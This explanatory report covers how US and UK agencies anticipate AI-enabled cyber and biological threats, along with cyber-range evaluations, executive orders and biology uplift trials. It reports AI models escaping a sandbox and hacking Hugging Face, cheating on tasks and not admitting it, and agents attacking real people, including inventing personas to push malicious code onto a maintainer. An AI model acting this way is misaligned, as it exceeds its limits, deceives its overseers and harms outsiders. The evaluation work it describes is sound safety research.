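# How governments anticipate and respond to AI-enabled biological and cyber threats

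## What governments need to see, and why biology and software differ

Governments routinely prepare for computer intrusions and disease outbreaks, and advanced artificial intelligence is complicating both jobs. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. They may also help people acquire or design biological agents, though researchers disagree about how much. Governments therefore try to learn of these abilities early, work out what they mean, and have people and equipment ready before someone uses the models to cause harm. Most leading developers are American, so much of this work falls to U.S. federal agencies.

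The people who know most about the models do not work for those agencies. In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, that called this "a public problem in private hands". Government laboratories built the first nuclear weapons, and the early internet grew out of Pentagon research, so officials had firsthand knowledge of both technologies. But private companies built modern AI. Private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI in 2024, while the government's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, received between $10 million and $20 million in fiscal year 2025.

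Companies can't assess these risks alone either, because they know their models but lack the government's classified intelligence and experience with weapons. Since early 2024, the AI developer Anthropic has assessed its models for nuclear risks with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration.

Timing matters because, as Egan and colleagues point out, abilities that appear in a frontier model consistently appear a short time later in cheaper, foreign or openly released models. Testing today's best model therefore shows what many more people will soon have. It may also be the last chance for some kinds of control, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall the copies.

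### From observation to action

Governments handle these threats in five steps: observe, assess, warn, decide and act. Observing means gathering facts about what AI systems can do, who has them and how people are misusing them. Officials call the resulting knowledge situational awareness, a phrase AI researchers also use for a model's awareness of its own situation. One source of facts is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do in a given field, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had completed more than 40 of these evaluations by May 2026.

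Assessing is working out what the facts mean. Much of this work is judging uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with other available tools, such as an internet search. Assessment also includes foresight, the organised study of what may happen next, using forecasts, scenarios and scanning for early signs. A warning passes the assessment to people who can use it. An official with the legal power to choose a response then decides what to do, and acting means carrying out that response, such as releasing a software patch or a vaccine.

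An episode from late 2026 showed most of the chain in public. American developers disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. On 2 December, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal systems, issued a joint public statement. The Paypers reported in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* that the administration had also sped up an upgrade of the country's cryptography that a presidential order set in motion in June. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) The last link is harder to see,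 because the agencies named neither the affected systems nor a deadline, so a bank could not tell from the statement what to upgrade or by when. The whole sequence also depended on companies disclosing what they had found.

They might not always do so. American developers mostly share models and findings with the government voluntarily, and Egan and colleagues relay a report that lawyers advised one frontier developer against helping with government assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, for fear of liability and regulation. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Congressional Research Service analysts saw a similar gap in Executive Order 14409. The order is the basis of a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and a major developer can decline to take part.

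Governments also need to put together the facts they collect. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that the government already had the intelligence it needed to anticipate them, but that separate agencies held it and had not shared it. Assessments can also overstate a threat. In early 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Egan and colleagues argue that acting on such speculation would have done the country serious harm, though this was harder to judge at the time.

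Warnings can also fail because they never reach anyone outside government. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Officials may still be able to read its findings, but a hospital or water company deciding how much to spend on defence cannot.

Governments can be slow to act even on a timely warning. Federal rules typically take two to three years from proposal to final form, and the national plan for responding to cyber incidents went eight years without a substantive revision. Governments can also decide quickly but ignore the assessment. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration forced the model offline in 2026, but a contest among presidential advisers settled the outcome, and the test results had little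 apparent influence. Neither CAISI nor the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can compel anyone to listen, but Transformer found that UK AISI appears to carry more weight across its government.

One remedy is to agree on the response in advance. Officials choose an indicator, which is an observation that suggests a threat is approaching. They then set a trigger, which is the level of that indicator at which a named body has agreed to take a stated action. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, called for clear triggers of this kind in biology before a crisis.

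Governments also have limited power to act. In 2024, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect a flawed remote-access product within two days, but it could only encourage private banks and hospitals to do the same.

Egan and colleagues sort this work into three capacities. They define situational awareness as detecting, analysing and communicating what AI can do, which covers the first three links. Policy agility, or agile policymaking, is the ability to change rules and use legal powers quickly when a risk materialises. Incident response is the ability to contain the damage from an incident and learn from it. It requires surge capacity, meaning people and resources that an agency can add quickly in a crisis and release afterwards. The capacities support one another. For example, responders can use test results to decide what to rehearse, and officials may learn from an incident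 that a rule is out of date.

The framework is useful because it separates knowing about a threat from being able to act on it, and a government can be good at one and poor at the other. It covers biology in less detail. Egan and colleagues stress that many of the most important responses to AI risks, including biodefence, lie outside AI and take time to scale up. But their recommendations for incident response start from CISA's playbooks for computer intrusions and name no health agency. They start with cyber risks because they consider them nearer, and they expect that agencies could extend the playbooks to other dangers later. How well that would work depends on how similar biological and cyber attacks are.

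### How a biological attack differs from a software attack

Biological and cyber attacks differ first in what the attacker needs. The weapon in a computer intrusion is code, so someone with a capable AI model, an internet connection and a flaw to exploit can attack thousands of targets from another continent, and can adjust and retry a failed attempt the same afternoon. A biological attacker has to obtain physical materials and make something that works, which takes laboratory skill that written instructions only partly convey.

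These extra steps give defenders places to intervene. The best-known intervention is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA or RNA to order check orders and customers for signs of danger. The Hindustan Times reported in *Silicon meets DNA* that researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, warn that no single safeguard will be enough. They favour layers of safeguards: restrictions on access, screening of precursors, detection of misuse, and then deterrence and response.

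Biology also makes observation harder in one respect. General AI ability has grown with computing power, so a government can guess that it should look at the few companies with enormous data centres. But biologists also use biological design tools, specialised models that work with genetic or structural data, and the Hindustan Times notes that a fairly lightweight one can already do novel design work. A government that watches only those companies will miss some of these tools.

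Biological and cyber attacks also differ in when they are noticed. Network operators can watch their traffic and sometimes catch an intruder in the act, although skilled intruders can stay hidden for months. A biological attack may come to light only after people fall ill, and the first patients may look much like the victims of a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident, so doctors and public-health laboratories have to start work before they know the cause. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that governments have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents, which are more common but usually do less harm.

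Attribution, working out who is responsible for an attack, is difficult in both fields. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense judged that the United States is still not fully ready to attribute the next biological attack, in a summary carried by Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* in November 2026. In software, AI agents create a newer attribution problem. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published the same month, senators wrote that banks sometimes cannot tell whether an AI agent in a customer's account is working for the customer or has gone rogue.

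Biology and software differ most in their remedies. A programmer can write a patch once and millions of machines can download it, and defenders can use the same models as attackers to find the flaws first. But the senators pointed out that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months. In October 2026, AI uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind millions of websites, and some governments and companies shut their sites down while they made repairs.

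Still, months is a long time in software but a short time in biology. A medical countermeasure (a vaccine, drug, diagnostic test or similar product) has to go through development, trials and manufacture, and then health workers have to get it to people one at a time. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* that engineers can keep hardening code, but nobody understands the human body well enough, or can alter it freely enough, to do the same. He concludes that part of the defence has to happen outside the body, including by stopping people from making weapons.

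The word "vulnerability" means different things in software and biology. In software it is a flaw in code, usually in an identifiable product whose maker can fix it. Attackers most value zero-day vulnerabilities, which have no patch because the people who could fix them don't know about them. In biology a vulnerability is a weakness in the screening, detection, immunity, or supplies of drugs and protective equipment that protect a population. For example, American border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocol for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Closing a gap like that takes training, equipment and an agreement about who does the testing. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), divides biological defence into prevention,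 detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience, and a weakness in any of these would count as a vulnerability.

Biological and software threats overlap somewhat. Companies that screen DNA orders rely on software, and in October 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI protein design tools could alter dangerous toxins enough to evade that software. The researchers worked with industry and government on patches, as they might have for a flaw in an operating system. According to Egan and colleagues, some of the fixes were still incomplete at the start of November.

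Software researchers can usually publish the details of a flaw once a patch is out. A weakness in human immunity has no comparably quick fix, so publishing its details could inform attackers for years. Agencies therefore have good reason to be more secretive about biology, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check their judgement.

### When the AI agent is the intruder

The main concern in both fields is people who misuse AI on purpose. But AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking actions themselves, can also do harm by doing things their operators never asked for. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. CNAS described the incident as the first publicly known of its kind.

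In October the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, named such events "control incidents". The term covers cases where one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits their operator has set, as the National Law Review explained in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident, and a single event can be both. If an agent obeys commands that an outsider has hidden in a web page, the agencies treat it as instructed, which puts the case closer to misuse. Distinguishing control incidents from misuse will often require logs that only the operator has.

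Control incidents matter for biological and cyber threats because they test the same channels. A developer that is slow to report a runaway agent to the government would probably also be slow to report a criminal. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. An incident report may concern misuse, a breach or an agent that has exceeded its permitted scope. The office that receives it may not know at first which of these it has, but the victim needs to shut the intruder out in any case.

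### Who does what

No American agency holds all five links. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (June 2026), a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, covers more than a dozen offices. It has no entry for a health agency, because cyber capabilities prompted the current arrangements. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those that exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. The order sets no such threshold for biology. Horizon expects that offices with experience of biological incidents would become more prominent if AI changed biology as abruptly as it has changed hacking.

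In October 2026, the White House added a temporary task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations on matters including cybersecurity and biosecurity, TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI's official name changed that autumn to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

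| Body | Main duties | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Tests frontier models before and after release; is the AI industry's main point of contact in government | CAISI |
| National Security Agency | Decides which models are covered frontier models; oversees the security of classified and military networks | Horizon |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Defends civilian federal systems, issues binding orders to civilian agencies and advises critical infrastructure | Horizon |
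| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse that validates software flaws and sets priorities for patches | Federal Register |
| Energy and its national laboratories | Supply supercomputers, classified facilities and expertise on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Horizon |
| Health and Human Services | Tracks disease and develops and stockpiles medical countermeasures; has no named task in Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
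| Director of National Intelligence | Leads the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI | Horizon |
| White House offices | Coordinate the agencies and advise on how they test models | Horizon |
| UK AISI | Tests frontier models and passes findings to other parts of the British government; has no direct regulatory powers | Transformer |

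## How governments test models for hacking ability

Governments test a model's hacking ability by giving it a goal, some tools and a set of deliberately vulnerable computers, then measuring how far it gets. Before a model is released, officials want these test results, which suggest how much damage someone could do with it. CAISI and UK AISI both run such tests, and Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA its own process. UK AISI's work is the easiest to follow because it publishes a good deal about its methods.

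### From access to report

Evaluators first need access from the developer, which neither institute can demand. In September 2025, UK AISI said that Anthropic and OpenAI had shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that access varies enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements (Compare the Cloud, *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*).

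The next step is to turn off the model's safeguards. Developers usually release frontier models with classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. If the classifiers stayed on, the test would partly measure them instead of the model. Turning them off shows what the model could do for someone who got around them or stole the model.

A language model only produces text, so evaluators need a scaffold, a program that runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a typical one. The model alternates between reasoning and acting, and can use the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. When the record of its work gets too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold condenses it.

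Evaluators then set a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. UK AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model.

Governments test models on short and long tasks. In the short tasks, called capture-the-flag challenges, the model must find and exploit a weakness, then retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. UK AISI has 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest typically require more than ten years in the field. Long tasks use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent must chain many steps. Both kinds run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that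 separate the agent from the evaluator's systems.

Evaluators repeat each task because models don't behave the same way every time. Much of the scoring is simple, since the agent either found the flag or didn't, but someone also has to check how the agent got its result. In July 2026, UK AISI wrote that every model it had checked for cheating (taking actions outside the scope of the task) had tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often showed no sign of it. If nobody checks a score against the record of the run, it may therefore credit a model with an ability it doesn't have.

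In the last step, UK AISI reports the results to the rest of the British government and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses. This can happen quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' notice of what the model could do before anyone was due to be able to download it.

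### The 32-step attack

UK AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and must steal data from a protected internal database. This requires it to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines, and reverse-engineer programs. The designers divided the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

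In April 2026, UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. On a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections before it reached the industrial equipment.

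The results changed within weeks. In UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, up from the 2 of 10 that Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

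Ten runs is a small sample, though. If the runs are independent, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so some of the gap between three completions and six might be luck. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because no model had completed it before.

Versions of a model that differ like this can share a name. The research group Epoch AI explained in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Anthropic gave the much stronger version to the participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. UK AISI's first score therefore seems to describe a weaker model than the one those organisations received. An official who reads a test result needs to know which checkpoint the evaluators used and whether the developer has kept training it since.

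By summer, more models could finish the range. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that four publicly released models with private weights had done so, and the best two finished in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 runs and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It was further behind on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The strongest models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

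The evaluators had disabled the safeguards on the American models, but they didn't need to for Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A malicious user would therefore face different obstacles with the two kinds of model, a difference that scores for raw ability don't capture.

UK AISI has also begun to test whether models attack targets they weren't asked to attack. In a September 2026 test listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. The test measures behaviour as well as skill, so its result can't be compared directly with the number of steps a model completes on a cyber range.

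### How a score can mislead

A weak test setup makes a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI normally caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones. Six of those tasks would take a human expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap in place, and solved the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the cap. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and a determined attacker can pay for more.

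The scaffold matters for the same reason. UK AISI uses a simple one for its short tasks and acknowledges that a better one would raise the scores. It also made no special effort to improve the performance of the open-weight models it tested in July, so it probably underestimated their ability slightly. When a model fails, officials learn only that it failed with those tools and that budget.

Passing a test can also overstate a model's ability. The Last Ones has a route to the database because its designers put one there. Nobody defends the network, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so it can make thousands of noisy attempts with no consequence except the tokens used. On a well-defended network, a burst of failed logins might alert someone who locks the account or disconnects the machine, which could end the attack after a few steps. UK AISI therefore said it could not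 tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

Other researchers also found, in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), that an AI agent could take over two simulated networks when no one was defending them. The networks' weaknesses included default login details and reused passwords. UK AISI expects that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it is building harder ones with active monitoring and real-time response.

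These results still matter for real networks, because many of them are small and poorly monitored. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once someone had given it access to the network. The simulation may closely resemble the network of a hospital with no security staff. Executive Order 14409 names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with cyber defence.

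### When a test reaches real people

The conditions that make a test informative also make it risky. In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two ranges using seven models and 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' classifiers and left internet access on, because a human attacker could go online and download tools. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

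UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) documents 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

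UK AISI's general security monitoring detected the behaviour three days after it began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The evaluation itself had no live monitoring. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear impossible without going out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also introducing live monitoring and checking that the agent can solve each task by the intended route. The drawback is that a tightly confined agent may score lower than one with a real attacker's freedom. I still expect most evaluators to accept this drawback, because only one volunteer's alertness kept the agent's attack from succeeding.

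### CAISI's agreements with developers

In the United States, testing depends on voluntary agreements with companies. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

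The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of advanced models that were still unavailable to the public in May. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators could compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about real attackers.

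Evaluators from other parts of government can also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. This partly makes up for CAISI's position in a civilian commerce department, because people who know about weapons or intelligence can help design tests and interpret the results.

The public sees little of this work. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. But the government has published detailed results before. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (December 2024) described the agent's design, the number and cost of attempts, the uncertainty in the scores and the review of transcripts. An outside expert could use such a report to judge whether the test setup was too weak.

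### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, a presidential order created a second route for testing models, through the NSA. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The process measures models' advanced cyber abilities and sets the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Before designating a model as covered, the NSA's director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

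Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The Federal Register text does not specify how long those partners must have the model before the public gets it. The government and the developer choose the partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A water company, for instance, might use a covered model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals had a model as capable.

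UK AISI and CAISI produced their preliminary report on Kimi K3 within a week of its release, so thirty days may be enough to run a cyber range many times. It leaves less time to investigate a surprising result or retest a newer checkpoint. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could be too short to identify some risks, and that narrow criteria could leave out some dangerous models. Section 3 also rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models, so the government could learn that a model is dangerous and have no power under this section to delay its release.

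The administration finished the framework on time. On 4 August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a White House official as saying that it was complete and that talks on next steps had begun. Developers now had a process they could join, but it did not publicly establish who could become a trusted partner. Two months later, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, found that there were still no explicit public criteria for choosing them.

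### Who should do the testing

The NSA has two advantages as a tester. The first is expertise. It defends military networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it knows how skilled intruders work and what stops them. That knowledge could help with the biggest weakness of public ranges, which is that nobody defends them. UK AISI made a related argument in October 2024, writing that state-backed evaluators can draw on national-security expertise that others lack. The second advantage is secrecy. A developer could train a model on a public benchmark such as ExploitBench and raise its score without making it much better at hacking in general, and rival governments would learn from a published threshold what the United States considers dangerous.

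The main objection is that no outsider can check the NSA's work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark's token cap is too low or a task has a faulty prompt, no independent expert can notice. UK AISI published the mistakes it made with its prompts, but the same mistakes in a classified test might stay hidden for years.

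Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who know the field, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. She accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers both manageable.

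I think this would catch technical errors but provide less independence than it seems to. The centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would have no stake in a developer's success, but they might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was wrong. An assessor that also reported to Congress or a civilian agency would be freer to report such errors.

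Liu's other proposal is easier to adopt. She wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and without published criteria, a bank or utility that the government turns down can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked the right contacts.

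A civilian evaluator such as CAISI has the advantage that it can tell the public what it found. The Kimi K3 assessment gave hospitals and small companies a usable warning without explaining how to carry out an attack. CAISI also has working relationships with five leading developers, some of which may be more willing to share a model with a standards body than with a spy agency. But the Congressional Research Service found no provision for public transparency in the earlier agreements, and a civilian evaluator loses much of its advantage if it doesn't publish its results.

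The two approaches could be combined. The NSA could keep its test tasks and threshold secret while CAISI published the general method, the checkpoint tested and a plain summary of the result. Section 3 does not require this arrangement. It gives NIST a consulting role but does not mention CAISI, so a developer that already has a testing agreement with one part of the government must still decide whether to approach another.

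## How governments test what models add to a biological attacker

An AI agent can attack a simulated network on its own, so evaluators can directly observe whether it succeeds. A biological attack still needs someone to do the laboratory work, and governments want to know how much a model would help that person. Evaluators give models written exams, ask experts to probe them in conversation, and occasionally compare how people perform in a laboratory with and without AI. Each method is closer to a real attacker's situation than the one before it, but takes longer. One group gave an unreleased model a full set of exams in about a week, while the largest laboratory trial took a team more than a year.

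Most of the public evidence comes from private groups. Because CAISI no longer publishes its research, outsiders can't tell how much biological testing the government does or what it has found.

### Written exams

The biosecurity group SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. One of its exams, World Class Bio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The newer version scored 53.2% and beat every expert who took the exam except one, who answered only two questions.

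Exams like this measure knowledge, but much laboratory work is figuring out why an experiment failed. To test that skill, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. It has 322 troubleshooting questions, some with images, about things virologists mostly learn at the bench. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. The percentages look low partly because a question can have several correct answers, and the model has to select all of them.

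METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, explained in an article on testing policy that companies could once cite models' below-expert scores on these exams as evidence that the risk was small. Models now beat the experts on most of these exams, so companies can no longer rule out the danger this way. But a high score doesn't prove that the danger exists, because nobody has to carry out the model's advice in the exam.

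Grading is also a problem, because experts are slow and expensive at marking written answers. In a RAND report, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried automating the grading and concluded that they needed a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy before they could say how well it worked.

Some researchers also test people who use the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. This is direct evidence of uplift, but only for work done at a computer.

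### Experts in conversation with a model

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model so its developer can fix any weaknesses they find. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats, did this for an AI company in the summer of 2025. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reported that the chatbot explained to him how to plan a mass killing. Other scientists shared transcripts in which chatbots gave detailed advice on several stages of an attack.

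Conversations can reveal abilities that an exam misses. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with the GPT-5.5 versions. When given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. It is very unlikely to have copied the plan from its training data, so this is fairly good evidence that it can reason about research.

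In the same conversations, the model usually withheld practical details and offered only general direction, but the scientists could sometimes weaken a refusal by describing a harmless purpose. In SecureBio's automated tests, the model sometimes declined a task but then gave part of the answer. SecureBio judged that the refusals probably limit what a novice can get, but that an experienced scientist might still benefit from advice on which problems to tackle and which tools to use.

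Refusals also make a model's ability harder to measure. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on dangerous human pathogens, so its high score on the rest is weak evidence of how it would do on the whole exam. Developers can get around this by supplying a version that doesn't refuse. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested both the version OpenAI expected to launch and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards.

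The main weakness of red-teaming is that the tester is an expert. Relman can tell which parts of an answer are right and knows what to ask next, while a beginner reading the same transcript might follow a wrong step for weeks. Red-teaming also usually lacks a comparison group, so an alarming conversation shows what a model will produce but not how much it adds to what the person could have found elsewhere.

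### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 that addressed both problems. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

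Participants worked in a supervised laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, but none involved a dangerous pathogen. The organisers gave participants safety training and a list of goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

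The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference.

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

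The researchers also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter, having no effect, or more than doubling it. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85%. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance, because they chose it after seeing the results.

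The participants' conversations with the models help explain the modest results. People could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Assembling DNA was harder, because the models had to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got both wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

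The trial also shows that a model's exam score can be a poor predictor of results in a laboratory. The models available to participants included o3, which had already outscored 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write exam questions in technical language that a novice wouldn't know how to use, and that a novice may not recognise a bad answer. Participants may also have used the models badly. The models could analyse images, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

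### What the trial leaves open

The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect from those models, but the trial was too small to give more than weak evidence against a moderate one. The organisers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and far fewer did. At the success rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

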